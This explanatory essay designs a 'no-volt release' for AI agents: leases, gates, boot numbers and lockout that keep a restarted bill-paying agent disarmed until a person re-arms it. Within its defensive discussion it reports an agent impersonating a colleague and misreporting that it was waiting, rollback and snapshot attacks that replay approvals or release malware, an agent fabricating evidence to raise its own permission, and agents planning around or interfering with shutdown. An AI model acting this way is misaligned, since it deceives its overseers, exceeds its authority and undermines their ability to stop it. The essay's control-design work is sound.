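Pausing for approval before a payment is much like requiring someone to press a start button. Khan tested what happens when several processes act on the same approval at once, which could happen after an outage if, for example, two copies of a worker program both start.

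When two processes delivered the same approval to one LangGraph task, the effect happened twice in each of ten repetitions. With sixteen processes, it happened sixteen times in every repetition on both databases Khan tried. Across 40 combinations of database, process count and timing, 400 approvals produced 2,628 effects. LangGraph's saved state recorded a single outcome, so again only the external count showed the duplicates.

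The fault occurs because LangGraph checks whether the approval is unused, runs the step, and marks the approval as used only after the step finishes. Any other process that checks in the meantime also finds the approval unused and runs the step. When Khan made the step last two seconds, four processes arriving within a second of each other all ran it, every time. A step that waits for a bank's response would leave the approval usable until the response arrives.

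A motor starter can't fail this way. Once the contactor has closed, pressing a start button again does nothing, so two people pressing separate start buttons start the motor only once. To get the same result, software has to claim the approval in a shared record before acting on it. Khan wrote an optional add-on that does this, and in every repetition it let one process through and refused the other.

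LangGraph also applied the first answer again when Khan sent a different answer to an approval request that had already been answered. This happened in all 80 runs with real language models, 40 on each of two Claude models. In an earlier run, the agent repeated its tool call with the old value, even though the new decision had changed that value.

Khan tested particular versions from mid-2026 and doesn't estimate how often these failures happen in practice. The failures can be avoided. DBOS, a workflow engine built to recover from crashes, passed all of Khan's tests, although it took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval.

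### Why the outside world does not roll back

A checkpoint records the agent's own state, so restoring one does not change the bank's records. Suppose the bill-paying agent's last checkpoint shows eleven invoices paid, and the power fails during the twelfth payment. The checkpoint will look the same whether the request was never sent, the bank was still processing it, the bank paid but the reply was lost, or the reply arrived but the agent lost power before saving it.

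Databases and payment systems have had this problem for decades, but language models make it worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional program retries by sending the same request again, whereas a model rewrites the request and may word it differently. A service that recognises repeats by comparing requests may then treat the second as a new order.

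In one reported test run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and said for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have cleared the confusion from its memory, but the account would have kept its new name.

Wang and colleagues then used the language model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

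### Retrying blindly and checking first

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks, such as booking a train or submitting a refund, where the first attempt returns an unclear status. In one version of each task the action went through, and in the other it didn't. An agent that always tries again fails the first version, and one that always assumes success fails the second. Looking up the booking or refund before deciding works in both.

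*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often actions are duplicated when a request is repeated without checking whether the first attempt worked. A simulated service carried out each request, but its reply was dropped, which left the agent with the same uncertainty as a badly timed crash. Two small open-weight models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the reply was lost, software that repeated the call up to three times caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials. More capable models didn't solve the problem. The rate was 66% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

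Sah and colleagues later compared blind retry with software that checks before retrying, using four tasks. The figures show the share of runs that recovered, counting only runs where the agent could do the task without a fault.

| When the fault struck | Blind retry | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything had changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

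Checking does no harm in the first row and helps a great deal in the third. It does poorly in the second because of half-finished changes, such as a database table that exists but is missing from the catalogue. The agent has to repair these changes as well as detect them.

Checking can also mislead a restarted agent. If the bank's lookup returns "not found" for a payment, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, list three possible explanations: the payment failed for good, it is still in progress and will go through later, or it has gone through and the lookup is out of date. A retry is harmless only if the payment failed for good. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) applies the same caution in its recovery checks, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that checking alone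 leaves a small window for duplicates.

The window can be long. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Liu et al., 2026) introduces Limbo, a simulation in which some requests take effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sends them, with a median of about nine minutes. In the paper's tests of late requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 25%.

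These delays are the benchmark's own settings, but they suggest an unplanned benefit of making an agent wait for a person. An agent that restarts and checks within seconds may do so before a late request has landed. With Limbo's range of delays, about 87% of late requests would have landed within an hour, so a person who arrives after an hour would usually find that the request had already landed.

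A more dependable remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software sends with a request so that the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. Agents in Limbo re-sent 432 late requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. When Sah and colleagues made every service in their benchmark able to recognise repeats this way, recovery rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

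The key works only if the service supports it and the agent sends the right one. In their original set-up, only three of twelve services supported it. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key along with an invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose the valid key every time.

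Sometimes even a careful check can't establish whether an action took effect before a crash. The software in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) records each action and, after a crash, looks for evidence at the service that the action did or didn't take effect. If it finds no evidence either way, it leaves the action marked as unresolved, and a person has to find out what happened, for example by calling the bank about a payment.

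### Whether a restarted agent repairs its mistakes

An agent might recover from a bad restart by noticing and repairing the damage. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested something close to this in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 points at which an agent had just made a mistake of its own, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models resume from each saved state. Most of the models were therefore continuing from another model's history, as happens when an owner upgrades the model between a crash and a restart.

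Even the best model completed only 16% of recoveries without help. In one set of tasks with simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task-success test, but 40 of those left the original mistake in place, such as a duplicate payment. An owner who checked only whether the task was done would have missed those mistakes.

This is difficult partly because some mistakes could not be undone. The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 had one. But the models often failed even where a fix existed, perhaps partly because agents overlook evidence they already have. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

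In one of the three sets of tasks, telling the model that it had made an error, or even which action was wrong, changed almost nothing. Describing the mistake and providing a repair plan raised corrections of fixable errors from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts. With such a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in another set, fully recovered from 13 of 18 fixable errors. After a real outage, someone would first have to work out the repair plan.

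## How to build a no-volt release for an agent

An outage erases a motor starter's "on" command, but it leaves an agent's permissions intact because developers want checkpoints, schedules and stored passwords to survive. A no-volt release for an agent therefore requires keeping its permission to cause effects where an interruption reliably ends it. The design below follows the starter part by part, and existing systems supply several of the parts.

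The test case is the bill-paying agent, which has reached the twelfth invoice, for $1,800 owed to a paper supplier. Its software sends the payment order to the bank, but the power fails before the software can record the result. When the power returns, the agent must not pay the supplier twice or lose track of an order the bank may still be carrying out.

### What should count as losing power

A starter responds only to voltage, but an agent can lose its place in the work while its computer still has power. The design should therefore disarm the agent if the outside world may have changed in ways the agent's records don't show, or if the software now running differs from what the owner authorised.

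| Event | Disarm the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process crashes | Yes | An effect may have been under way |
| The computer reboots | Yes | An effect may have been under way, and people may have acted during the gap |
| The agent moves to another machine | Yes | The old copy may still be running |
| The network connection fails | Only if the failure outlasts the lease | A short gap changes little, and a long one is like an outage |
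| A credential expires | Only if a person has to renew it | Software replaces many credentials routinely |
| The agent loses its working context | Yes, unless the software shortened it in a planned way | The model no longer has the facts behind its next step |
| The model version changes | Yes | The owner authorised a different model |

A crash should disarm the agent even if it restarts within two seconds, because it may have sent a payment just before it stopped. An orderly reboot should disarm it too, since the owner may have shut it down for a reason.

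Moving an agent carries a risk that moving a motor doesn't, because the same software can run in two places at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two successors. If each successor inherits the limit, the pair can spend 200. Starting a new copy and retiring the old one in separate steps has a similar flaw, because a crash between the steps can leave both copies able to pay. Zhu and Wang's protocol makes both changes in a single database transaction.

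A network failure needs a threshold, like the voltage at which a contactor opens, and the length of the lease can serve as one. But if the agent loses its connection to the language model and can still reach whatever issues the lease, its software could keep renewing the lease for hours and then carry on with an old decision. The software should stop renewing whenever it can't reach the model.

For credentials, a no-volt release should distinguish a technical token, which may expire every hour by design, from a grant that a person made. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents limited-scope mandates signed by a person. When such a mandate expires, only a person should be able to replace it.

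The working context is the text the model receives at each step. When it grows too long, agent software commonly replaces the older parts with a summary. The agent can stay armed after this if the owner's rules and the work log are stored elsewhere. A mismatch between the context and the agent's files is more serious, and it can arise while the process keeps running. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records a clean result. A rollback then restores the infected files but leaves the clean result in the agent's record, so the agent may release the malware as verified. They demonstrated an attack of this kind on Hermes Agent, whose rollback command restores the project's files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

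A model can also change without a restart, because it often runs on another company's computers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change of model or prompt among the events that should end an agent's authority, and recommends new approval when the agent gains a tool. The agent's software can enforce the rule on model changes by comparing the model's version identifier at each call with the one the owner approved.

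*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a less strict rule for agents that change. The owner sets a fixed ceiling on the agent's permission. Below that ceiling, the current permission can fall freely but rises only on evidence of good performance. This would spare the owner some interruptions. However, as the paper acknowledges, an agent that can fabricate the evidence can raise its own permission to the ceiling, so requiring a person's decision is safer for payments.

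### The latch

The obvious latch, a line in the agent's settings that reads "armed", stays on through a power loss like a toggle switch, so the software has to delete it each time it starts. If the start-up code fails, the line stays. An agent with access to a command line could also write it back, and so could anyone who restores the settings from a backup.

A small service on another machine should instead grant the permission as a lease, which expires after a short set time unless the agent's software renews it. In a 1989 paper that Zhu and Wang cite, Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases as a way to keep copies of files consistent across computers. Each lease applies only to the agent's current boot (one continuous run of its software) and covers a limited set of effects, such as paying approved suppliers up to $2,000 an invoice and $10,000 a day.

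After each boot, a person logs in to the permission service once and re-arms the agent. The agent's software then renews the lease every few seconds, much as the current through the holding contact keeps a starter closed. If the renewals stop for long enough, the lease expires, and the service won't issue another until a person re-arms the agent.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) already grants an agent's extra permissions as leases. It sets the length of each lease by dividing 60 minutes by a weight for that kind of permission, so permission to read can last 60 minutes and permission to write 20. When the time is up, the issuer withdraws the permission whether or not the agent cooperates. Any credential the agent obtains under a lease must expire no later than the lease does. These leases limit how long an agent holds a permission, whereas a no-volt release also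 requires a person to act before the agent gets it back.

The latch works only if every effect passes through it, so the design needs a gate, a program that checks the agent's lease before carrying out its payments, messages and deletions. Only the gate should hold the bank password. An agent with its own copy is like a starter whose coil has a separate supply, because it can keep paying after the permission has gone. *Agent Authenticator* criticises the common practice of giving agents broad secrets that work for whoever holds them. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) supports putting the check outside the agent framework. In its tests, frameworks' own stop controls could let effects through, and a check at the point where the tool acts closed every gap measured. That result covers only effects that pass through the check.

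The gate also has to check the lease and release the payment as one step. If it waits five seconds between checking and sending, a stop order given during the wait comes too late. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the same requirement. It ties each authorisation to a numbered period, called an authority epoch, and the last component before an action takes effect must confirm that the period is still current.

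At least one widely used program already starts this way. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and encryption keys for other software. According to HashiCorp's *Auto-unseal Vault using Azure Key Vault*, a Vault server always starts sealed, which means it can't decrypt its own data and can do nothing until someone unseals it. By default, several people each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them must enter their shares. HashiCorp's documentation states that each server in an installation must be unsealed separately. HashiCorp concedes that this becomes painful with many installations, and it offers automatic unsealing through a cloud provider as an option. Turning that on changes the server from three-wire to two-wire control, and an owner with many agents will be tempted to make the same change.

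### How long a cut-off agent can act

Suppose a lease lasts *L* seconds from when the service issues it, and the agent loses contact with the service at time *T*. No renewal can reach the agent after *T*, so its last lease expires no later than *T + L*. The agent can therefore order effects for at most *L* seconds after losing contact.

With a 60-second lease renewed every 20 seconds, an agent can keep acting for 40 to 60 seconds after contact with the permission service fails, because its latest lease is at most 20 seconds old. This time limit matters when the agent can still reach the gate but neither can reach the service. If the gate and the service share a machine, an agent that loses contact with that machine can't act.

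This argument assumes that the gate measures the time. An agent's computer may freeze for ten minutes and then continue with its clock ten minutes slow, so a check on that computer could accept an expired lease. A slow clock at the gate also extends the limit, but only by the amount of the error. The limit covers only when the agent can order a payment, and a bank may carry out the order hours later.

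An agent that orders a $2,000 payment every five seconds could use up the $10,000 daily limit in less than half a minute, well within a sixty-second lease. Each lease should therefore carry its own smaller spending limit, perhaps $4,000, which the gate enforces without contacting the service. A cut-off agent then has to stop when its lease expires or it reaches that limit, whichever comes first.

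A shorter lease reduces this exposure but makes the agent easier to disarm by accident. The 60-second lease survives any network fault shorter than 40 seconds, provided the software keeps trying to renew. If the permission service goes down for more than a minute, every agent that uses it loses its permission, just as a brief power cut stops every machine in a workshop. A company with fifty agents would then have to re-arm all fifty, so it has good reason to run the service on more than one server.

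### From power loss to re-arming

The agent passes through four states.

| State | Permission | What the agent can do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | A lease that the software keeps renewing | Read, report and cause effects within its scope | A disarming event |
| Power lost | A lease that nobody is renewing | Nothing | The computer starts again |
| Disarmed | None | Read, report and look up uncertain effects | A person re-arms it |
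| Re-armed | A new lease for the new boot | Cause effects again, except any that are still uncertain | The next disarming event |

In the supplier example, the agent is on its 41st boot. At 14:02:50 its software renews the lease, which now runs until 14:03:50. At 14:03:04 it writes an entry in the work log with the invoice number, the amount and an idempotency key, the label that lets the bank recognise a repeated order. It sends the order one second later, and at 14:03:06 the power fails. The lease expires while the computer is off.

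Recovery is possible because the agent writes the entry before sending the order. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that is built around this sequence. Before an effect, the system records what it is about to do and reserves the permission for it. It then sends the request and records the outcome. What it does after a crash depends on which of these steps it had completed.

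| What the records show | What that means for the supplier | What Agent libOS does |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The order never went out | Nothing, since there is nothing to recover |
| An entry, and certainty that sending had not begun | The order never went out | Cancels the entry and releases the reserved permission |
| An entry, and sending may have begun | The bank may have paid | Marks the outcome unknown, treats the permission as used and does not resend |

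The paper supplier's payment belongs in the last row. Agent libOS never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that a request failed. It can resolve an unknown outcome only with a check that a developer installed beforehand for that service, such as looking up the bank's receipt. Until the outcome is resolved, a long-running task that depends on the payment shows the status "needs_attention" and does not continue by itself.

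The software should treat the permission as used, even though that assumption will sometimes be wrong. If the bank never received the order, someone has to approve the payment again, which takes a minute. If the software restored the permission after the bank had already paid, the supplier could be paid twice, for a total of $3,600.

Zhang tested this by crashing the software at six points in the sequence while a separate ledger counted the requests that reached the service. No request went out twice, and a second restart left the records unchanged. Zhang also gave the system 100,000 recorded effects, 1,000 of them unfinished, and it resolved all 1,000 when it restarted. These tests cover the recovery software, which is the part a latch depends on, and not the model's judgement.

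The order of the start-up steps matters too. Agent libOS deals with unfinished effects before it clears old reservations, because a reservation may be needed to work out what happened. It recovers tasks last, and only then accepts new work.

Agent libOS provides only part of a no-volt release, because most permissions survive a restart and a task with nothing uncertain in it can continue without a person. It would stop the bill-paying agent from paying the twelfth invoice twice, but not from paying a thirteenth that the owner had found to be fraudulent during the outage. The proposed design also makes the agent wait for a person to re-arm it.

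When the agent's software restarts at 14:20 in the supplier example, the permission service gives it boot number 42 but no lease. The software finds the unfinished entry and uses the saved key to ask the bank about it. This query needs a separate read-only credential, because the password that allows payments stays with the gate. The bank replies "processing", so the agent reports one uncertain payment and eighteen unpaid invoices.

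At 15:05 the bookkeeper re-arms the agent. If the bank shows the payment as complete by then, the software records the result and goes on to the thirteenth invoice. If the bank still shows it as processing, the agent can pay the other suppliers while the gate continues to block the twelfth invoice. The latch ensures that somebody has the chance to check before re-arming the agent, but what they should check is a separate problem.

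### How a snapshot can bring old permission back

An outage erases a motor starter's run command by opening its holding contact, but some systems can restore everything in an agent's memory. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in isolated virtual computers, can save a snapshot of the files, memory and running processes, and Wu and colleagues point out that one snapshot can start several copies. Each copy resumes where the program was when the snapshot was taken, so it still has the old lease in memory and skips the start-up steps that would have disarmed it.

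Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this lets an agent reuse a one-time approval. In their scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. An employee then rolls the agent back to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When the service checked only the approval's digital signature, both attempts at reuse succeeded, because using a signature doesn't invalidate it. The service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

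*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests for this weakness as part of an audit of nine agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and pause them for approval. The audit rolls each runtime back and presents the same approval again. A runtime gets only a partial pass if it normally accepts an approval once but acts on it again after a rollback.

A lease's expiry time prevents only some of this. Suppose the cloud provider had taken a snapshot of the bill-paying agent at 14:02:55, ten seconds before the order went out, and restored it at 14:03:30. The lease in memory would be valid for another twenty seconds, so the restored copy would order the twelfth payment again. It could then renew the lease and keep running indefinitely.

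A fresh boot number prevents this. The permission service keeps a counter for each agent, and whatever starts the agent, whether from a checkpoint or a snapshot, must first request the next number. The service then cancels every lease with a lower number. The restored copy still presents number 41, but the current number is 42, so the gate rejects the payment. This works even if the copy can't detect that it was restored, just as a starter doesn't need to detect an outage.

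The design is weakest when somebody starts a snapshot without asking for a new number. The service can catch many of these cases by issuing a new one-time code at each renewal. A copy from an older snapshot would present a code that the original had already used, and the service would disarm the agent. This check fails if the snapshot was taken after the last renewal and the copy starts before the lease expires, so the owner has to make sure that only the approved launcher can start the agent.

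Zhu and Wang's protocol is the closest published match to this boot number. An outside ledger gives each new version of an agent a fresh sequence number and checks that number before every protected effect. Restoring an earlier version also produces a new number, even if every file is identical, and doesn't give the agent back money it has spent. In their tests, the protocol gave the right result after crashes at 16 points and under 32 orderings of competing requests. Unlike a no-volt release, it is designed to stop permission from multiplying as agents change and copy themselves. It requires independent evidence before a new version can act, and a person's approval is only one form of that evidence.

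The service's own records must not go backwards either. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report from 2024 in which a single-use Vault token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot. If a company restored its permission service from last week's backup, the counter might return from 42 to 38, and the service would soon issue 41 again. After any restore, the service should cancel every lease and restart its counter at a number far above any it could have issued.

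### What to forget and what to keep

After a power loss, a no-volt release for an agent has to preserve the agent's record of its work, such as the twelfth payment, but clear its permission to act. A motor starter can clear everything because a motor has no unfinished work.

| Information | After an interruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lease | Forget | It is the "on" command |
| Unused approvals and "always allow" settings | Forget | People gave them before the interruption |
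| The work log | Keep | It shows what the agent has done |
| Uncertain effects | Keep, and block repeats | The outside world may have changed |
| Money spent | Keep | A restart should not refill the budget |
| Standing prohibitions | Keep | The reason for them still applies |
| Lockout | Keep | Only a person may clear it |

Losing a prohibition by mistake is worse than losing a permission, because it can cost money that nobody gets back rather than just cause a delay. Yet existing software often makes prohibitions easier to lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running and remember, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it or let it lapse. An agent's permissions therefore tend to last, while a prohibition may exist only as a sentence in its conversation. If the owner typed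 "never pay the paper supplier's new account without calling me" and the software later summarised that conversation, the rule could disappear. The rule belongs in the permission service, where the gate can apply it whatever the model's context contains.

The work log should not serve as a source of permission. A line that reads "bookkeeper approved invoice 13" records an approval given before the outage, but a model may treat it as permission to pay now. A fraudster who could add text to the log could exploit this. Zhang makes the separation a formal rule in Agent libOS, where no event, audit record or past result can count as a credential. The system also lets a revocation override any older permission in a restored checkpoint.

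An entry that the agent can read isn't enough to stop it from repeating an action whose outcome is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer $500 and then crash. After each restore, the agent made up a new reference number, and the simulated bank accepted the repeat as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The gate should therefore block any request to pay the twelfth invoice, not just one with the old reference number.

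They also outline a more flexible gate that uses a second language model to compare each request after a restore with the recorded ones. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the gate returns the recorded reply without acting. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the gate blocks it until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. They have not built this gate, and note that the second model could make mistakes. For invoices, a simple match on supplier and invoice number is more predictable.

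The software should be just as cautious with the spending record. Suppose the first eleven payments came to $7,400 of the $10,000 daily limit. If the software counted only confirmed payments, it would show $2,600 left. It should also count the uncertain $1,800, which leaves $800. Agent libOS handles reserved budgets similarly, charging the maximum when it has no better measurement of an uncertain request.

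### Lockout

A stop order, unlike an interruption, gives reason to think that the agent did something wrong, so it needs a stronger state than disarmed. That state is lockout, in which the agent stays stopped even after a power cycle and only a person can clear the lockout.

Controls for gas and oil burners, which light the flame, monitor it and shut off the fuel if something goes wrong, have long made this distinction. The European standard for them, EN 298 (Slovenian edition, SIST 2023), defines two kinds of lockout. A volatile lockout ends when someone resets the control by hand or when the mains power goes off and comes back. A non-volatile lockout ends with a manual reset "and by no other means".

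The drawback of volatile lockout is that losing power clears it. If a burner shuts down because of a fault and the power fails that night, the burner can start again in the morning although nobody has looked at the fault. A householder can also clear the lockout by switching the burner off and on, perhaps without knowing that there was a lockout.

The LME7, a burner control from Siemens, is an example of the stronger kind. According to *Basic Documentation LME7*, its lockout persists through a mains failure, and a red lamp stays lit while the control has power. To clear the lockout, someone holds the reset button for about one second, but less than three. The reset works only if all the contacts in the line are closed and the supply voltage is not too low.

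Restarting is also the most common remedy for misbehaving software, so a volatile lockout is especially unsuitable for agents. Suppose the bookkeeper learns at 16:00 that the paper supplier's new bank details came from a fraudster, and orders the agent to stop. At 18:00 a technician, unaware of this, reboots the server to install an update. If the stop order existed only in the agent's memory, the reboot would erase it, and a colleague who found the agent disarmed might re-arm it as a matter of routine.

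The permission service should therefore store the lockout, along with who ordered it and why. The reboot gives the agent boot number 43, but the lockout remains, and the service rejects every attempt to re-arm the agent. *enclawed* (2026), which adds security controls to AI assistants, already lets an operator lift a pause but makes a stop final for that session. If an agent can open a new session after a reboot, the stop has to apply to the agent, not just to one session.

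Clearing a lockout should leave the agent disarmed. Resetting a burner only allows it to start when it receives a start signal. That signal can come from a thermostat, so a burner in a cold house may light without anyone asking it to. If clearing the lockout also re-armed an agent with a queue of unpaid invoices, the agent could likewise start paying them without being asked. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, similarly separates approval from action. When a person approves a waiting action, the system records the approval and then evaluates the action again under its current rules, which may still forbid it.

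The agent must also have no means of clearing its own lockout. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies this rule to agents that halt because their behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the measured drift falls below a threshold within a set time, the software may recover by itself. If it stays above the threshold for the whole period, the software can no longer end the halt, and the agent can't adjust its baseline to do so.

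How long a problem lasts is a reasonable test for drift but a poor one for payments, since a transfer to a fraudster is over in a second. A stop order from a person or an attempt by the agent to get around the gate should lead directly to lockout, however brief the problem was.

The person who clears the lockout doesn't need to be in the same room as the server. Burner standards also allow remote resets, and the earlier edition from SIST (2012) added requirements for them. In the example, the bookkeeper could clear the lockout from home the next morning, after the bank has frozen the fraudulent account and someone has corrected the supplier's details. The agent would then be disarmed on boot 43, with the twelfth invoice still blocked.

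## Where an agent differs from a motor

The case for giving agents a no-volt release rests on an analogy with motors. Written out as an argument, it has four premises, all of them roughly true of a table saw:

1. A stopped machine does no harm.
2. The machine has one supply, so losing that supply stops all of it.
3. The danger comes at the moment when the power returns.
4. The machine behaves the same however long it is going to stay off.

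If all four premises hold, keeping the machine off until a person starts it removes the danger with very few drawbacks. Each premise is weaker for an agent, but that alone doesn't decide whether an agent should wait for a person. A false premise may remove the reason for waiting, or it may only mean that another safeguard is needed as well.

### What a stopped agent leaves running

A saw blade coasts for a few seconds after the power fails and then stops, but an agent's effects can continue throughout an outage because other computers carry out its instructions. Suppose the bill-paying agent had also rented a server for $3 an hour to read scanned invoices, told the bank to pay an insurer on Friday, and started a helper agent that emails suppliers about missing paperwork. Suppose too that the power failed just after it deleted another supplier's old bank details and before it entered the new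 ones.

| Left behind | What happens while the agent is off | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server | Charges continue, reaching $186 over a 62-hour weekend | An end date, set when the agent rents the server |
| Queued payment | The bank pays on Friday, even if the owner has since changed insurers | A list of queued orders that the owner can cancel without the agent |
| Helper agent | It goes on emailing suppliers, and nobody handles the replies | A lease that ends when the main agent's lease ends |
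| Half-finished change | Colleagues can't pay the supplier by hand, because the bank details are gone | A log entry, written beforehand, that lists both steps |

Half-finished changes are probably the hardest to fix, since checking before a retry seldom repaired them in the tests by Sah and colleagues.

These leftovers count against a no-volt release in one respect. An agent that restarted by itself could shut down the rented server within minutes, but a disarmed agent can only report that the server is still running, and each hour spent waiting for a person to re-arm it costs another $3.

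Automatic restart is not a reliable remedy, though. If the agent rented the server after saving its last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the server and may rent a second one. Either way, the owner needs a list of what the agent has started, stored where an outage won't affect it. The gate is the natural place to keep that list, because every effect already passes through it. The gate could also refuse any server rental without an end date. On that date the server should stop but keep its disk, since erasing the disk might destroy the scanned invoices.

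The first premise is therefore false for many agents, but the rule still holds with this addition. The rule only requires that a stopped agent do less harm than one acting on out-of-date information. That is usually true of an agent that pays bills. It is false for an agent that does a job like a sump pump's, so such an agent needs an exemption.

### When a power cut stops only part of an agent

Agents normally depend on more than one power supply, while motor starters do so only occasionally, when the coil draws on a separate source. The bill-paying agent's software may run in the office, its language model in another company's data centre and its scheduled tasks in a third place. A power cut at the office stops only the software running there.

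If the gate was on the office server, nobody can make a payment through it after the power loss. If it runs elsewhere, the helper agents and scheduled tasks can continue.

An agent can also be restarted without its owner noticing an outage. Companies often run several copies of an important program, and when one fails, a supervisor program starts another on a different machine. The new copy may resume the work from a shared checkpoint within seconds, but the old copy may have left it unclear whether a payment went through.

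Agents can also be numerous. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited a July hack of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, by a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents. Cutting power to one machine would be a poor way to stop a swarm that size. A company must also know which agents it has before it can disarm them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* reports that Microsoft is extending its discovery support to 60 types of local agents.

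An owner then has to decide how much of an agent to disarm when one part fails. Disarming all of it is the cautious choice, but the more machines the agent runs on, the more often someone has to re-arm it. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, the chance that at least one of *n* machines fails is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for twenty machines and 39% for fifty. Someone would have to re-arm a fifty-machine agent about two days in five, often because of a failure that affected no payments.

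It is better to disarm by task than by machine. Disarming only the failed machine is too narrow, because its replacement would start with full permission and no knowledge of what the old copy had just done. If a worker fails while paying the twelfth invoice, the gate blocks that payment and disarms whatever takes over the worker's task, while the other workers continue. If the coordinating agent fails, all its helpers lose their permission too.

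For that to work, a helper's lease has to expire no later than the lease of the agent that started it. If each agent could give its helpers a fresh sixty seconds, an agent that lost contact with the permission service could start a helper just before its own lease ran out, and the helper could do the same. With three levels, effects could continue for up to 180 seconds after contact was lost, three times as long as the owner intended.

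This difference rules out the simplest version of the rule, in which a power cut at one location disarms the agent. The version built on leases still works, because a lease expires when contact is lost, wherever the power failed. Unlike a motor starter, it must also keep a record of which workers and helpers belong to which task.

### Errors in ordinary running

A no-volt release acts only after an interruption. If agents do most of their harm during ordinary running, requiring a person to re-arm them after power loss would not prevent most of it.

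The limited evidence suggests that most agent failures don't follow a restart. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined came from a faulty plan or policy, which can happen without an outage, and the mistakes in *SecondChance* were also the agents' own. A no-volt release would have had no effect on the Hugging Face hack unless something had first interrupted the agents. But researchers chose these failures for study, so we can't tell from them what share of real incidents follows a restart. A company could measure its own share by recording how long after its last boot the agent made each wrong payment.

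An agent's actions can be most dangerous just after a restart, even if restarts account for little of the total harm. In an invented example, an agent pays 600 invoices a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, which makes 0.6 wrong payments a month on average. It restarts automatically once a month, with a 5% chance of a wrong payment each time, which adds 0.05. Even a perfect no-volt release would then prevent only about 8% of the errors. If the same agent restarted on each of twenty working days a month, restarts would add one wrong payment a month on average, and the release could prevent more than 60% of the errors.

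The real risk at each restart may well exceed 5% if the agent's framework repeats finished work after a crash, as LangGraph did in Khan's tests.

On the same figures, the rule can still be worthwhile. Re-arming takes one human decision a month and prevents up to 0.05 wrong payments. Having a person approve every invoice takes 600 decisions and prevents at most 0.6, or 0.001 each. Assuming the person decides equally well in both cases, an owner with little time gets fifty times as much protection from each restart decision as from each invoice approval.

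The third premise isn't really true of the saw either. A saw can take off a finger in ordinary use, so it has a blade guard as well as a no-volt release, and nobody treats the guard as a reason to omit the release. An agent needs an equivalent of the guard, and one option is to disarm the agent while it is still running. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft set out controls in October 2026 that let a company block an agent, partway through a task, from changing data while still allowing it to read. The result is much the same as the disarmed state, but a suspicion triggers it instead of an outage.

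A false third premise therefore limits what the rule can achieve but does not make it useless. The harm would come if an owner fitted a no-volt release and then stopped checking the agent during ordinary running.

### An agent that plans around the wait

Unlike a motor, an agent that plans can change what it does before an outage based on how long it expects to be off. Suppose the bill-paying agent has instructions to clear every invoice by 17:00, the server will restart for an update at 15:00, and the bookkeeper usually takes three hours to re-arm the agent. The agent would clear the most invoices by rushing them through before 15:00 with fewer checks, or by getting the update postponed.

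Such a plan doesn't require any wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that staying on is a subgoal of almost any objective. It also quotes its co-author Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, an agent can't clear the invoices without permission to pay. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with their own shutdown in some settings, while others allowed it.

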